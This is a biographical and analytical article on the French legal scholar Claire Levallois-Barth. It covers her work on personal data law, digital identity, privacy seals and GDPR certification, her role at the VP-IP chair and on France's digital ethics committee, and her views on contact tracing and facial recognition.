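# Claire Levallois-Barth: career and work in data protection law and digital ethics

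## Legal training, university post and field of research

Claire Levallois-Barth (born 1970) is a French legal scholar who specialises in personal data protection, the law on what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. She is Associate Professor in Law at IMT Atlantique in Nantes, according to the *Research Team* page of the Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles (VP-IP), a sponsored research programme on the values and policies of personal information. She co-founded the chair in 2013 and coordinates it. She previously held a post at Télécom Paris, an engineering school called Télécom ParisTech for part of her time there. Both schools belong to the Institut Mines-Télécom (IMT), a public group of engineering and management schools. She has also sat on the CNPEN, France's pilot national committee on digital ethics.

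The biographical notes from her publisher, the research chairs and the ethics committee omit the university, year, title and supervisor of her doctorate, and any publication of the thesis.

The earliest firm date in Levallois-Barth's career is 2007, when the Brussels publisher Bruylant released *Sensitive data protection in the European Union*, a 250-page book she wrote with Anne Cammilleri-Subrenat, a specialist in European security and defence policy. In data protection law, "sensitive data" usually means a short list of matters, such as health, religion or political opinion, that get stricter protection. The book uses the term much more broadly. Cammilleri-Subrenat and Levallois-Barth (2007) found no single category of sensitive data in EU law, so they examined EU sources, Council of Europe texts and the law of the 27 member states, and identified three classes: personal, business and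 defence data. The second half of the book covers the exceptions that states make to free movement on the grounds of their essential interests. They thought the resulting patchwork made a European "public order" urgently necessary, which would also define the Union's values more sharply.

The author note in a publication by Cammilleri-Subrenat and Levallois-Barth lists Levallois-Barth as a Senior Research Scientist at Télécom Paris, so she was at the school by about 2007. It also lists her as a research member of CERIC, a centre for international and European law at the university in Aix-Marseille, but this does not show where she studied.

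### Rank and outside roles

By May 2014 Levallois-Barth's title was *maître de conférences en droit*, according to the opening slide of *Données personnelles* (2014), her talk on smart cities. She may have changed jobs between 2007 and 2014, or "Senior Research Scientist" may have been a loose English label for the same job; neither document gives the date of her appointment. A job notice from the Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles shows that she belonged to the department of economics and social sciences. The advertised post was under her supervision and called for skill in explaining law to non-lawyers, which teaching law at an engineering school also requires. Her biographies mention that she taught law but list no courses.

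A *maître de conférences* holds a permanent academic post one rank below full professor. English has no exact equivalent, so translations of her title vary. The Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles (2018) uses "Associate Professor in Law" in its bilingual brochure. The biography from Chaire C3S, a research chair on connected cars and cybersecurity, uses "lecturer in law", and the English page of the CNPEN uses "Professor of Law".

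"Professor of Law" is almost certainly a translator's shortcut rather than a sign of promotion, since English speakers often call anyone on the professorial ladder a professor. The VP-IP chair's documents support this reading. They list the economist Patrick Waelbroeck, another of its founders, as *maître de conférences* in 2014 and *professeur* in 2018, so the chair did update people's titles when they were promoted. Levallois-Barth is still listed as *maître de conférences en droit* in the press kit that the Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles (2021) issued in September of that year, and as "Associate Professor" on the team page that places her in Nantes.

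Outside the school, she has held several advisory and editorial roles. The Chaire C3S and CNPEN biographies both list her, without dates, as associate editor of the scientific journal *Annals of Telecommunications*, a member of the scientific committee of the International Cybersecurity Forum (FIC), and a member of the Data Privacy Expert Panel of the French insurance group AXA. At the time of the 2007 book, she also sat on the board of the AFCDP, the French association of data protection officers. These roles put her in regular contact with engineers and with the people responsible for companies' compliance.

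Chaire C3S describes her field as the changes that digital technology brings to fundamental rights and freedoms, with particular attention to big data, connected objects and certification as a source of trust. The list of her articles kept by the Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles includes a piece on data protection by design for the review of the French gendarmerie (2018) and a technical paper on auditing how organisations use people's data, written with the computer scientists Nesrine Kaâniche and Maryline Laurent (2020). She also wrote an article with the lawyer Jonathan Keller on whether people may alter their own personal data (2024). Most of her entries on the list from 2021 on concern digital identity. She has also written for general readers on subjects from the GDPR to facial recognition, mainly in I'MTech's *Claire Levallois-Barth* series.

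### The law behind her work

French data protection law goes back to the *loi Informatique et Libertés* of 6 January 1978, which also created the CNIL, the national data protection authority. An EU directive followed in 1995, and then the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 25 May 2018. Training material from Université Paris 1 presents the GDPR as a continuation of the 1978 law. That is right for the basic concepts, but the GDPR greatly changed who checks compliance and when.

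Personal data means any information relating to a living person who is identified or could be identified, either directly or by combining it with other information. A photograph, a voice recording or a customer number is enough, even without a name.

The hard part of defining personal data is deciding who must be able to identify the person, and by what means. On her 2014 slides, which follow the French statute of the time, Levallois-Barth counts every means that the organisation holding the data, or anybody else, has or could obtain. Read literally, this is extremely broad, because if one company somewhere can link a serial number to a customer, the number is personal data for everyone who holds it. The preamble to the 1995 directive had already limited the test to means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the GDPR's preamble adds cost, time and available technology as factors.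 Data that nobody could reasonably trace to a person is anonymous, and data protection law does not apply to it.

Most of the duties fall on the "controller". A set of university training slides, *données de la recherche* (Guillot, 2018), defines the controller as the person or body that decides the purpose, means and conditions of the processing. The duties apply equally to private firms and public bodies, with no exemption for teaching or research. In a university, the head of the institution or the director of the laboratory is legally responsible. A contractor that handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud host, is a "processor" and has its own, shorter list of duties.

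The CNIL advises organisations and the government, carries out inspections, and issues fines. For its first decades, much of its work came before data processing started. Under the 1978 law, a public body had to ask for the CNIL's opinion before it created a computer file on people, and a private firm had to file a declaration. This suited the computers of the time. Braibant (1998) told the Prime Minister in *Données personnelles et société de l'information* that the 1970s were a period of big systems in big organisations, above all government departments. Over the next twenty years, processing speed, storage and communication capacity each grew a thousandfold. A regulator can review the plans for a few large government files, but not for every customer database in the country.

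Guy Braibant's report was about bringing the 1995 directive into French law, which France was slow to do. Senator Alex Türk reported on the bill in March 2003 (*Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Lois constitutionnelles*), and parliament passed it only in August 2004. Under the new law, organisations still normally had to declare their data processing to the CNIL, but riskier uses required its authorisation. The law also excused organisations from ordinary declarations if they appointed a data protection "correspondent", an early version of today's data protection officer, the profession that the AFCDP represents.

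The GDPR went much further and replaced most prior formalities with accountability, which means that the controller must comply and be able to demonstrate it at any time. The controller keeps a record of its processing, builds protection into systems from the design stage and, for processing likely to put people at high risk, carries out an impact assessment before it begins (Article 35). If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, it must consult the CNIL before processing begins. Otherwise the CNIL intervenes afterwards, through complaints and inspections, and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

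A reasonable objection to this arrangement is that the organisation that wants to run a risky project is also the first to judge it, and a weak assessment may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The defence is that a declaration was often just a form that organisations could fill in without thinking about risk. Much depends on how often the authority inspects and on whether outsiders can tell a careful controller from a careless one. Certification is one way to help them do so, which partly explains why Levallois-Barth has spent so much time on it.

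### Which city data are personal: the 2014 talks

Levallois-Barth gave two talks on these concepts in 2014, while the GDPR was still a draft. The slides for her smart-city talk, dated 16 May, work through a complete case. She presented *The EU concept of Personal Data* on 10 July at a conference of the Innovation & Regulation in Digital Services Chair.

In those slides, she defines a smart city as one that collects and analyses data from transport, water, gas, electricity, telecommunications and video surveillance to run better. Her first example is benign, with street cameras that let the lighting adjust to the number of passers-by. Her second is Wellington, New Zealand, which she describes as using video surveillance to check on car accidents and facial recognition to spot offenders. She names privacy, freedom of movement and non-discrimination as the rights at stake, underpinned by dignity,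 which she ties to a person's autonomy.

The slides list video surveillance images as a form of personal data. If someone could recognise the people in the lighting cameras' images, the city is processing personal data, even though the cameras' purpose has nothing to do with any individual. A sensor that produced only a count of pedestrians would fall outside the law, because nobody could identify a person from the count.

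Most of the talk is about the smart electricity meter. Some of its data are obviously personal, such as the subscriber's name, address and telephone number. The meter's unique identification number is also personal because it can be traced to the subscriber. Levallois-Barth points out that consumption figures can reveal how many people live in a home, what their habits are and which appliances they own. The data therefore relate to everyone in the household, including people who never signed a contract with the electricity company.

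Once data are personal, the controller must set a definite and legitimate purpose, which limits what data it may collect and how long it may keep them. According to Levallois-Barth, maintaining the network does not justify permanent analysis of each home's consumption. The operator can find a faulty section from other meter readings, such as voltage changes or power cuts. It may collect the load curve (the detailed record of consumption over time) only after locating the problem, to see exactly which points need reinforcing. It may keep these data until it has solved the problem and planned the works. For billing, she cites the CNIL's view that one reading a day is enough for a standard subscription. The company may keep those readings for as long as the customer can dispute the bill. If another firm wants the data to sell insulation work, it may keep them until it has done the job.

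Each use also needs one of six legal grounds, and she illustrates three. A decree of 31 August 2010 obliged network operators to install smart meters, so they could rely on a legal obligation. Quarterly billing is necessary to perform the customer's contract. Optional services that need precise consumption data, and extra services from third parties, require free, specific and informed consent. The slides do not address a problem her analysis raises, which is that the subscriber's consent may not cover the other people whose habits show up in the curve.

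The legal ground for processing the data affects when people must be informed. For maintenance, a clause in the subscription contract and a leaflet at installation are enough. For tailored tariffs and outside services, people must receive the explanation when they consent. The data must be secured along the whole chain. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, evaluates and certifies the meters, while the right measures for the servers depend on whether the city, a contractor or a cloud provider stores the data. In every case, Levallois-Barth wanted a record of who had connected. As a reminder that this is difficult in practice, she mentioned a "famous operator" and 1.3 million prospective customers.

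She closed with the draft regulation, which she expected to bring more control and sanctions from the CNIL and a duty of thorough, regular self-examination. She advised organisations to keep documentation up to date, carry out assessments before a project starts, and use a label to signal trustworthiness. All three are in the final GDPR, as processing records, impact assessments and certification. Her advice came from a careful reading of the draft, and a city that followed it in 2014 would have had little to redo in 2018. Article 35 always requires an impact assessment for large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas, so a city-wide network of the lighting cameras she discussed would now need one before it was switched on.

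## Founding and running the personal information chair, 2013–2019

When Levallois-Barth gave her smart-city talk in 2014, she had been coordinating the VP-IP chair for about a year. Companies help pay for the chair, and academics run it. The brochure of the Chaire VPIP lists five founders: Levallois-Barth for law, the computer scientist Maryline Laurent, the economist Patrick Waelbroeck, the philosopher Pierre-Antoine Chardel, and Ivan Meseguer, who handled European affairs in IMT's innovation directorate. The launch announcement, IMT's *L'Institut Mines-Télécom lance une Chaire pluridisciplinaire sur les informations personnelles* (2013), names only the four academics. In it, IMT's scientific director, Francis Jutand, said that these researchers already worked on the subject separately and that the chair was new in making them work together.

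Chaire VPIP's *Dossier de presse* (2021) gives 9 March 2013 as the chair's date of creation, while VPIP Chair's *Inauguration of the Chair on April 9, 2013* describes a public launch a month later, before 150 people. The national library's record, BnF's *Institut Mines-Télécom. Chaire Valeurs et politiques des informations personnelles. France*, also gives March 2013, so the chair probably existed formally before IMT presented it.

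The founders chose five research themes:

- digital identities, the accounts and credentials with which people identify themselves online
- the management of personal information, including ways to automate compliance with the coming EU regulation
- "contributions and traces", or what people share on the internet, deliberately or not
- personal information in the internet of things
- policies of personal information, meaning criteria for judging how well a product or service protects data, which could also serve for a seal

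### Sponsors, regulator and coordinator

Each company signs a three-year agreement and can join at any time. The founding sponsors in 2013 were the bank BNP Paribas and the Imprimerie nationale, the state-owned printer of French identity documents, now called IN Groupe. The software company Dassault Systèmes was an associate sponsor, and the Fondation Télécom supported the chair financially. IMT's *La Chaire Valeurs et politiques des informations personnelles fête son premier anniversaire* (2014) listed Deveryware, a geolocation company, among the partners. In January 2015, Chaire VPIP's *La Lettre de La Chaire* (2015) announced that the telecoms operator Orange had joined.

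These companies had a commercial interest in what the chair studied. The Imprimerie nationale sells identity documents, and the chair's first theme was digital identity. BNP Paribas says in the press kit that it hoped to use client data to give shopkeepers aggregate information about their own customers' behaviour. The sponsors also saw some research before it was finished. Chaire VPIP's *Labels/marques de confiance et protection des données personnelles*, the job notice for a researcher on seals, scheduled a workshop with all the partners to discuss a first version of the analysis three months before the final one was due. That gave them a chance to comment, though it doesn't show that they changed anything. The published work includes positions, such as the case against a single digital identity, that a seller of identity systems or a bank wanting to use client data might not have chosen.

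The CNIL was a "qualified partner" of the Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles, which lists it apart from the sponsors. IMT had already signed a cooperation agreement with the CNIL in November 2012. On the chair's website, CNIL president Marie-Laure Denis describes the arrangement as a pooling of expertise, saying that a regulator facing such rapid change cannot work alone. The chair also studied the CNIL, because it issued its own data protection seals. Levallois-Barth wrote that the CNIL, like some private issuers, offered people with a complaint only a contact e-mail address.

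The press kit lists her as the chair's academic head. According to the job notice, she supervised a twelve-month project that required a survey of existing seals after three months and analyses after nine and twelve. The recruit also had to help with public meetings and write for the newsletter. In April 2014, Levallois-Barth publicly announced that a philosophy researcher and a doctoral student in computer science had joined the chair, and invited companies working on connected objects or transport to become partners. She edited the chair's two handbooks, its main publications in these years. The chair also ran a working group on the GDPR and held some events for partners only.

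The chair held 18 public meetings, the *Rencontres*, between June 2013 and October 2019. In October 2013 the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum presented "contextual integrity", the idea that a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The following April a gendarmerie colonel and a lawyer discussed the use of personal information in criminal investigations, and in June a co-founder of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net talked about tools that help people regain control of their data. In January 2016 the chair brought together the then president of the CNIL, a member of the European Parliament and a Commission director, three months after the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Levallois-Barth led the December 2018 meeting on how French public bodies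 were applying the GDPR.

### Rights, trust and economic value

At the launch in 2013, she said the aim was to create value from personal data in a "durable" way. That meant protecting people's data, privacy and freedom of movement, and helping companies offer products that people would accept. On her page in the press kit, she argued that people will not trust their digital surroundings enough unless organisations respect their fundamental rights, and that new products and services that use personal data cannot develop without that trust. She concluded that a company that wants lasting value must respect its customers' privacy and the control they want over their "informational image".

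This argument is convenient for a chair with corporate sponsors, because it presents legal compliance as an investment. It could still be true, but only if people can tell which companies treat their data well and enough of them avoid the others.

To collect evidence on this, the chair and Médiamétrie, a French audience measurement company, surveyed more than 2,000 people in March 2017 on how French internet users manage their personal data. They wanted to know whether users accepted the big platforms' practices or resisted them, for instance with ad blockers, and how this affected what people said, searched for and bought online. In her slides presenting the second handbook, Levallois-Barth (2018) cited the survey's finding that 76% of internet users thought a data protection seal would influence their browsing habits. A second survey followed in May 2019, a year after the GDPR began to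 apply. According to the VPIP Chair, it was meant to extend the first, and it added the public's view of the regulation's effects.

The 76% is weak support for her argument. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and saying they would prefer the safer website didn't commit them to using it. "Influence" could also mean anything from a moment's hesitation to a boycott. The chair had already held a meeting in January 2014 on the observation that users often know about surveillance and accept it anyway. If people keep using services they distrust, a company can make money for a long time without their trust. Comparing surveys from before and after the GDPR also can't isolate the effect of the law, because other events, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, happened between the two.

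Levallois-Barth kept the argument, which still appears in the 2021 press kit, but she also saw a danger in it. In her chapter on trust and law in *Signes de confiance*, Levallois-Barth (2018) traced it to a 2012 European Commission paper, which held that consumers without trust would hesitate to buy online and that strong data protection would therefore help growth. Law traditionally protects the weaker party because that party is weak, but here it protects consumers so that the market works. She left open whether this meant that the market had taken over the law or that the two had been reconciled. She also doubted that people exercise free will when they accept a site's terms with one click, especially if refusing locks them out. If she is right, heavy use of a service is poor evidence that its users trust it.

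### *Identités numériques* and the eIDAS regulation

The first handbook, Levallois-Barth's *Identités numériques* (2016), has eleven short chapters. Its main question, set out in an introduction by the philosopher Armen Khatchatourov, Chardel and Levallois-Barth, is whether the "unification" of digital identities is desirable. A man may be a football player in one setting, a job seeker in another and a patient with an incurable illness in a third. If the same identifier is used for him everywhere, somebody can combine the records into a single profile, which makes discrimination and surveillance easier. According to the introduction, companies were moving toward unification with tools such as the Facebook login on other websites, and states were doing so with national electronic identities.

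In the handbook's conclusion, *Conclusion. Identités numériques*, Khatchatourov, Levallois-Barth and Chardel (2016) grant that one identity and one login system for different contexts seem more "convenient" at first sight. Levallois-Barth had also made a security argument for unification in an earlier working paper for the chair. *Les enjeux de l'identité numérique* (Levallois-Barth, 2013) called for strong preventive action against online identity theft and described secure, standardised digital identities as a crucial matter for EU countries.

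Her main chapter in the handbook, written with the lawyer Delphine Chauvet, tries to set limits to this. They find two ideas of identity in the law. For the state, identity is a set of stable facts, such as name, sex and parentage, that distinguish one person from another. A French law of 1794 forbids citizens to use any name other than the one on their birth certificate. The European Court of Human Rights, however, has derived a right to personal development from the right to private life. Under this right, people can shape part of their identity themselves, for example by changing the sex recorded in the civil register.

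Levallois-Barth and Chauvet wanted a new "right to multi-identity" to extend this freedom to digital life. It would let people use different partial identities in different contexts and, where appropriate, keep their civil identity to themselves. The right would help give effect to "informational self-determination", which lets individuals decide when and how far others learn about their private lives. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised this principle in 1983.

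They measured EU law against this standard and found that it fell short. The eIDAS regulation of 23 July 2014, to which Levallois-Barth devoted a separate chapter of the handbook, covers electronic identification across borders and "trust services" such as electronic signatures, seals and time stamps. A member state may notify the Commission of its national identification scheme, which then has an assurance level of low, substantial or high. If a public service in another member state requires electronic identification at the substantial or high level, it must accept a notified scheme of at least the same level. States do not have to notify a scheme, or even have one. Among the trust services, a qualified electronic signature, the most demanding type of signature, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU.

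eIDAS provides only that the use of pseudonyms in electronic transactions "shall not be prohibited". Levallois-Barth and Chauvet objected that this falls well short of a right to use them. The provision does little to help a user if a website requires a real name.

Multiple identities could help fraudsters, and the handbook accepts that identification may be necessary for a bank transaction or in the fight against child abuse images. To reduce the conflict, its last chapter proposes a technique for proving an attribute instead of an identity. A buyer could, for example, show a certified proof of being over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. This works well where the seller needs only that fact, but it doesn't help with a tax return. Some trusted body also still has to know who the person is before it certifies anything, so the scheme protects people much less from that body than from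 shops and websites.

The chair presented the handbook at a meeting on 10 March 2016, according to Chaire VPIP's *La Lettre N° 3* (2016). The speakers included the head of the Imprimerie nationale and a BNP Paribas manager responsible for mobile wallets, so the case against a single identity at least reached people who were building identity and payment systems.

### *Signes de confiance*: what a seal is worth

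The second handbook grew out of the research on seals that the chair had announced in its first newsletter. The team interviewed lawyers, certifiers and other practitioners between October 2015 and September 2017, and published the French edition in January 2018. Levallois-Barth wrote or co-wrote five of the eleven chapters. Only one chapter has authors from different fields, computer science and philosophy, though researchers from all four disciplines contributed to the conclusion.

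Khatchatourov's opening chapter borrows a distinction from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. "Confidence" is the habit of assuming that things will work, for example that a car will start. "Trust" is a decision to take a risk, such as buying a used car from a stranger, and we blame ourselves if it goes wrong, whereas we blame the system when confidence fails. Levallois-Barth argued that recent law leaned towards trust. A French law of 2016 gave everyone the right to "decide and control" how others use their data, but she cited Nicolas Ochoa's objection that this leaves non-specialists increasingly helpless against powerful organisations on very technical questions. She also noted that the French and EU laws with "trust" in their titles never define it. The philosopher Hunyadi (2018), in *Les labels, « signes de confiance »*, took up this point when he spoke at the book's launch.

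A seal is meant to help with this problem by letting customers who can't inspect a company's databases rely on somebody who has. An issuer sets criteria, a company applies and usually pays, and an assessor examines its documents or systems. If the company passes, it can display the mark for a fixed period. *Les labels visant à prouver la conformité* (Levallois-Barth and Chauvet, 2018) covers seals, including the CNIL's, that are meant to show compliance with the law and sometimes more. A separate chapter on private "quality" seals is the most damning in the book.

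In *Les labels visant à susciter la crédibilité*, Levallois-Barth (2018) counted how many organisations held each French private seal. Two seals, one for algorithms and one for electronic voting, had no holders. Two rival cloud computing seals had nine and two holders. Only the trust mark of FEVAD, the distance-selling federation, was widely used, with more than 400 members, and data protection was only part of what it covered. An earlier seal for shopping websites had failed because well-known retailers saw no need for it and small ones could not afford it. This casts some doubt on the theory that trust is profitable, since the companies with the most customers apparently expected to gain nothing from a seal.

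Price was one obstacle. One interviewee put the limit for small and medium-sized firms at around €10,000, and thought they would readily spend €5,000. A lawyer described a start-up that did not find €40,000 excessive. Its technology was "extremely aggressive" towards personal data, and it wanted to reassure investors and customers. A seal may therefore appeal most to companies that give people reason to worry, which is dangerous unless the assessor is strict.

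Levallois-Barth found plenty of reasons to doubt that assessors were strict:

- A seal may cover some of a company's legal duties and leave out others, without the user noticing.
- A certificate for "data governance" shows that procedures exist, not that the company handles data well.
- Checks between the award and the renewal seemed rare. The Belgian seal BeCommerce was an exception on paper, with rules under which a bailiff picks 20% of holders at random each year for inspection.
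- Issuers rarely withdrew a seal and publicised it even less, although the fear of losing it is supposed to keep holders honest.

The underlying problem is that the issuer's income comes from the companies it judges. New issuers need a critical number of clients, so they have a motive to accept almost everyone and postpone strictness.

TRUSTe, the largest American privacy certifier, later renamed TrustArc, is her main example. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined 2,417 websites with its seal and found problematic cookie policies on 134 of them (under 6%), including 21 of the hundred most visited sites. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement in which TRUSTe paid $200,000. TRUSTe had renewed about 1,000 seals over several years without the checks it had promised.

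The chair also objected more generally that too many seals might relieve people of "all critical analysis". In the introduction, Khatchatourov similarly argues that seals reduce trust to outward signs and steer people towards preselected products, which may defeat the aim of giving them more power. This objection is serious when a seal is bad, because a user who might have hesitated now feels safe. It is weaker when the seal is good, since hardly anyone can audit a company's servers and people therefore had little critical analysis to lose. They also rely on inspectors for food and lifts, and this doesn't make them worse citizens. How much seals weaken people's judgement thus depends largely on who supervises the issuers.

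### Certification under the GDPR

The GDPR addressed that through certification, which Levallois-Barth (2018) examined in *Les mécanismes de labellisation issus du Règlement général* a few months before the regulation began to apply. Certification is voluntary. A company can apply to a data protection authority or a private certification body, and must give the assessor access to its data processing. The national authority approves national criteria, while the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, approves European ones. Only the European criteria can lead to a common European Data Protection Seal. A seal lasts at most three years, and the company can renew it.

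Private certifiers no longer supervise themselves. They need accreditation, which lasts up to five years, and must demonstrate expertise, independence and a complaints procedure. They must give the authority their reasons for granting or withdrawing a seal. The authority can order them to refuse a seal, withdraw a seal itself, and fine a certifier that breaks the rules up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Renewing seals without checks, as TRUSTe did, would have been much riskier under this system.

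Even so, Levallois-Barth describes a seal as only a simple presumption that a company obeys the law, and contrary evidence can defeat it. The company can use the seal to help show that it took suitable measures or chose a reliable contractor, and an authority has to take the seal into account when deciding on a fine. A seal can also support a transfer of data to a certified company outside the EU, if that company makes binding commitments to protect the data.

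Levallois-Barth thought the certification rules left too much open. They did not require consultation of industry or campaign groups on the criteria, and did not address the cost. Either the data protection authority or a national accreditation body could accredit certifiers, so a certifier might choose the easier route. Companies might likewise seek the least demanding national seal. If the authority issued seals itself, it might later have to punish a company it had certified, and a lawyer she interviewed feared it would favour its own seal holders. She wondered whether authorities short of money would do better to supervise the private experts.

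Nobody had settled how demanding a seal should be, either. A seal that requires much more than the law gives users useful information but may put off small companies. Companies can more easily get a seal that only confirms compliance, but then users learn just that the company does what the law already requires of everyone.

Her writing for a wider public that year was more upbeat. I'MTech published her article "GDPR: towards values and policies", which the VPIP Chair dates to August 2018. In it she treated the GDPR's arrival as a milestone and linked it to the chair's work helping companies, citizens and public authorities. In the handbook she had warned that Europe still had a long way to go before a seal could give people precise and credible information at a glance, and that the new schemes might just add to the confusion. The European Data Protection Board did not approve the first criteria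 for a European seal, those of the Europrivacy scheme, until October 2022, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply.

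## The national digital ethics committee and her views on surveillance, 2019–2021

While running the chair, Levallois-Barth joined the CNPEN, the pilot committee on digital ethics. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked for the committee in 2019, and France's national bioethics committee, the CCNE, set it up and housed it in its Paris offices. It first met in full on 4 December 2019, according to CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022), a compilation of its early work. The government wanted its advice on chatbots, self-driving vehicles and AI in medical diagnosis. It was called a "pilot" because it also had to propose how France should organise this kind of work permanently.

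The CNPEN had 27 members, five of whom also sat on the CCNE. Its director was the computer scientist Claude Kirchner, who, according to CCNE (2025), had earlier chaired the ethics committee of Inria, the national computing research institute. The compilation lists Levallois-Barth as a member but gives no appointment dates. Her profile on the CNPEN website mentions only her law post, the chair and her advisory roles, so she presumably sat as an academic lawyer.

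It is hard to tell what she contributed to the committee's work. The compilation lists the working groups behind four documents from spring and summer 2020: three bulletins and an opinion on digital tools for leaving lockdown. She was not in any of the groups. Her absence is most surprising for the opinion, because 21 of the 27 members contributed to it and it dealt largely with contact tracing apps, a subject close to her own field. The full committee voted on at least two of the bulletins, but the compilation gives only totals, such as 16 for, one against and two abstentions on disinformation. These texts therefore cannot be treated as statements of her views. However, she wrote signed articles for the chair on some of the same subjects.

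### Fundamental rights in the health emergency

The prime minister imposed a lockdown by decree on 16 March 2020, and within a week parliament created a "public health state of emergency", initially for two months, according to I-CONnect's *France 2020 developments in constitutional law*. In April, Levallois-Barth and four colleagues from the VP-IP Chair discussed the consequences for privacy in the chair's *Health and national emergency* (2020).

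The article begins with the benefits of digital networks, without which remote work and outpatient care would have been much harder and lessons at home impossible. But nearly everyone's working and private life now passed through these networks, often on services adopted in a hurry. The article mentions reports that the video service Zoom had shared some users' information with Facebook, and that teachers were holding classes on Discord, a chat service that some people called spyware.

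The five authors accepted that an exceptional situation called for exceptional measures, but only if each measure was necessary, proportionate, transparent and fair. They argued that governments should choose the least intrusive option and end it when the crisis ended. On the time limit, they quoted the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, who had told a parliamentary committee that proportionality also depends on a measure being temporary. They had in mind the Patriot Act in the United States and France's earlier state of emergency against terrorism, where lawmakers extended temporary powers and made some of them permanent.

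The article's notes also cite Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who worried about failing to use helpful tools. In April 2020 he wrote of a "responsibility for not using the tools we have in our hands". Refusing a tool that would save lives also harms people. The article's test allows for this because it permits whatever is really necessary. It doesn't say how much evidence of usefulness a government needs before it starts, and there was very little evidence at the time.

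French constitutional judges later applied much the same test. When parliament extended the emergency in May 2020, the Constitutional Council examined whether the limits on free movement and privacy were proportionate to the protection of public health. In January 2021 it ruled that extending pre-trial detention without a judge's decision was unconstitutional. Haguenau-Moizard (2021), in *The French Habeas Corpus and Covid-19*, took this to mean that a pandemic does not justify every restriction of individual freedom. As the authors had expected, the emergency rules were extended. Parliament renewed or replaced them several times, but this time the regime did end, when the last of the rules expired on 31 July 2022.

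### Contact tracing

StopCovid, the government's contact tracing app, was an early case for this test. Phones with the app detected each other at close range and exchanged pseudonyms. In the CNPEN's simplified account, a central server recorded which pseudonyms had met. Users who tested positive notified the server, and every phone checked daily with the server whether its pseudonym had been near an infected person. Switzerland and Germany preferred a decentralised design, in which each phone kept its own list of encounters and compared it with the pseudonyms of infected people, which were sent to all users. The centralised design requires more trust in whoever runs the server but sends information about infections to far fewer devices.

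In its press kit, the French government argued that the app could warn people immediately and could reach strangers who had shared a train carriage, which human tracers could hardly do. It promised that the app would be anonymous, voluntary and limited to the Covid-19 crisis. In April 2020, the CNPEN also argued that without an official app, people would install others outside French democratic control.

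The CNIL accepted the app in principle on 24 April 2020, provided that it served the wider plan for leaving lockdown and protected users' privacy. On 25 May it said the government could lawfully deploy the app to supplement human tracing. It also wanted a proper study of the app's usefulness after launch, and said the results should determine how long it stayed in use.

In September, Levallois-Barth and Ivan Meseguer wrote about the public debate over these apps in the VP-IP Chair's *COVID-19* (2020). They thought the debate had improved remarkably ("It was about time!"). People were discussing anonymisation, source code, running costs and dependence on Google and Apple, and had moved beyond both "blissful techno-solutionism and irrational technophobia". Levallois-Barth and Meseguer explicitly declined to argue for or against either design, or the existence of such apps.

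They offer little evidence for this. They refer readers to the chair's own Twitter posts and don't compare the debate with any earlier one. Their article is more useful on the results. On 26 August, Prime Minister Jean Castex had admitted that StopCovid "did not achieve the desired results", and Levallois-Barth and Meseguer agreed that its cost was hard to justify. They could have added that, under the CNIL's condition, an app that hardly helps to find contacts is difficult to call necessary, however well it protects the data.

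The government replaced StopCovid with TousAntiCovid in October 2020. ARS Pays de la Loire, a regional health agency, told people who already had the old app to keep it and said they would automatically be offered an update. In 2021 the app also began to store test results and vaccination certificates, which people then needed to enter many public places. The government had presented the app as a voluntary warning tool, but about a year later many people were using it as a pass.

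### Facial recognition

In *Facial recognition*, an I'MTech interview from the second half of 2020, Levallois-Barth explains that the GDPR governs most uses of the technology, while a separate EU directive covers its use by the police and criminal courts. Both laws treat biometric data used to identify a person as highly sensitive.

Under the GDPR, the starting point is a ban. An organisation that wants to use facial recognition has to:

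- find an exception that fits, such as explicit consent, someone's vital interests or a substantial public interest
- show that the use is strictly necessary and proportionate to its purpose
- check whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same thing
- assess the impact on people's rights and freedoms

The police directive requires "absolute necessity" and safeguards. Even then, police may process such data only if a law authorises it, the person has manifestly made the data public, or the processing protects someone's vital interests.

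Her example is a plan by the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region to test facial recognition gates at two high schools, in Nice and Marseille. The CNIL objected that this was disproportionate, since most of the students were minors and the only aim was to make entry quicker and safer. More guards or a badge system would have been enough. According to a text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the region had planned to get the students' consent. The CNIL still objected, so consent isn't enough to justify a system that fails the other steps.

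Levallois-Barth distinguishes between uses of facial recognition. Authentication checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks or an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport. She sees few legal problems here, because the user generally knows what is happening and the data usually stay on a card or device. Identification picks one person out of a group by searching a database, and she finds that these databases tend to grow. Shops can also track a customer's face from aisle to aisle, or read their emotions at the checkout, without learning their name. Advertisers defend this by saying they quickly anonymise the data, but she replies that the customer usually doesn't know it is happening.

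Even authentication can be controversial, as the French state app Alicem showed. It used facial recognition to activate an online identity account, and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged it in court in July 2019. Laura Draetta and Valérie Fernandez, two of Levallois-Barth's colleagues at Télécom Paris, wrote for I'MTech that press coverage had confused the app with Chinese-style surveillance and ignored more common uses of the technology that carry the same risks. They also blamed the state for testing the app mainly for technical quality and not involving the public early enough. Levallois-Barth's distinction helps clear up the confusion, but her reassurance about authentication is most convincing when people have another way to get the same service.

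She did not want a total ban on police use of facial recognition. She said it "can prove very useful" when the police know that a protest at a certain time and place may involve armed people, but that using it constantly on a whole region to prevent shoplifting would be "a completely different scenario". She also cited a British appeal court's ruling that summer against the Welsh police, who had no clear rules on whom they could monitor and had not properly checked their software for racist or sexist bias.

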